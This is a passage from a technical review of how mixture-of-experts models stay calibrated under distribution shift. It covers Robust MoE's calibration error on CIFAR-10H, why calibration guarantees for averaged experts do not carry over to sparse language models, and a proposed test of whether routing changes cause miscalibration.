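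Uniform flattening can't explain all of Robust MoE's advantage. With a temperature fitted to each model's output, Robust MoE has an ECE of 0.036 on all CIFAR-10H images and 0.115 on the hard ones, compared with 0.049 and 0.262 for the plain mixture. It is better on both, even if the temperature fit was imperfect. The plain mixture's mean confidence falls only from 0.98 on easy images to 0.91 on hard ones, while Robust MoE's falls from 0.82 to 0.63. The robust loss may simply stop the network from pushing nearly every training example towards certainty, which would preserve the difference between easy and hard inputs, but this could also happen in a single classifier.

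### From four output layers to language models

On CivilComments, the four experts have about 6,000 weights in total, on top of a text network with 66 million (own arithmetic). In a large mixture-of-experts language model, the experts hold most of the weights. They also output vectors instead of probabilities, so the theorems about averaging calibrated experts don't apply inside the model, though they do apply when a developer averages the final predictions of several complete language models.

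The guarantee for hard routing doesn't extend to models that run one expert per layer either. With 16 layers of 64 experts, a token can take any of 64¹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, paths (own arithmetic). The guarantee would require the model to be calibrated separately for every path and confidence level, and no dataset could be large enough to verify that.

Proposition 4.1 carries over if the configuration includes the routing weights and expert outputs from every layer and token. But such a configuration is practically unique to each question, so the condition for staying calibrated under every shift is the same as for a dense model, namely that the confidence must be right for each question. Wong and colleagues conjecture that the failure persists in large sparse models, and plausibly gets worse, because those models have more configurations for a shift to reweight. They leave testing this to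 future work. However, having more configurations doesn't by itself make the errors within them larger.

Some evidence suggests that distribution shift changes routing in language models. Saliencro and colleagues report that harder and more ambiguous inputs flatten the routing distribution in a mixture of LoRA adapters, and that accuracy with four adapters per token fell to 50.3%. The doubts about the regular patterns in their accuracy tables apply here too.

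*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) applies a related kind of robust training to models with top-K routing. To imitate plausible routing mistakes, it replaces each token's chosen experts with ones from the middle of the router's ranking. The robustly trained model's loss rose 4.3% less than the baseline's. On 60,000 examples from six unfamiliar groups of benchmarks, the experts' losses became more even, but the average loss barely changed. Because these tests measure loss, they don't show whether the training improves calibration.

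One could test directly whether a change in routing patterns causes a language model's miscalibration after a shift, even if its experts aren't calibrated. One would group the model's answers to familiar questions by confidence and by which experts had the most weight in a given layer, then measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. If routing is the cause, these gaps should predict the new error once each group is weighted by how common it is in the new data. If the gaps within the groups grow instead, the model has become less accurate on the same routing patterns, and something other than the change in routing is the cause.
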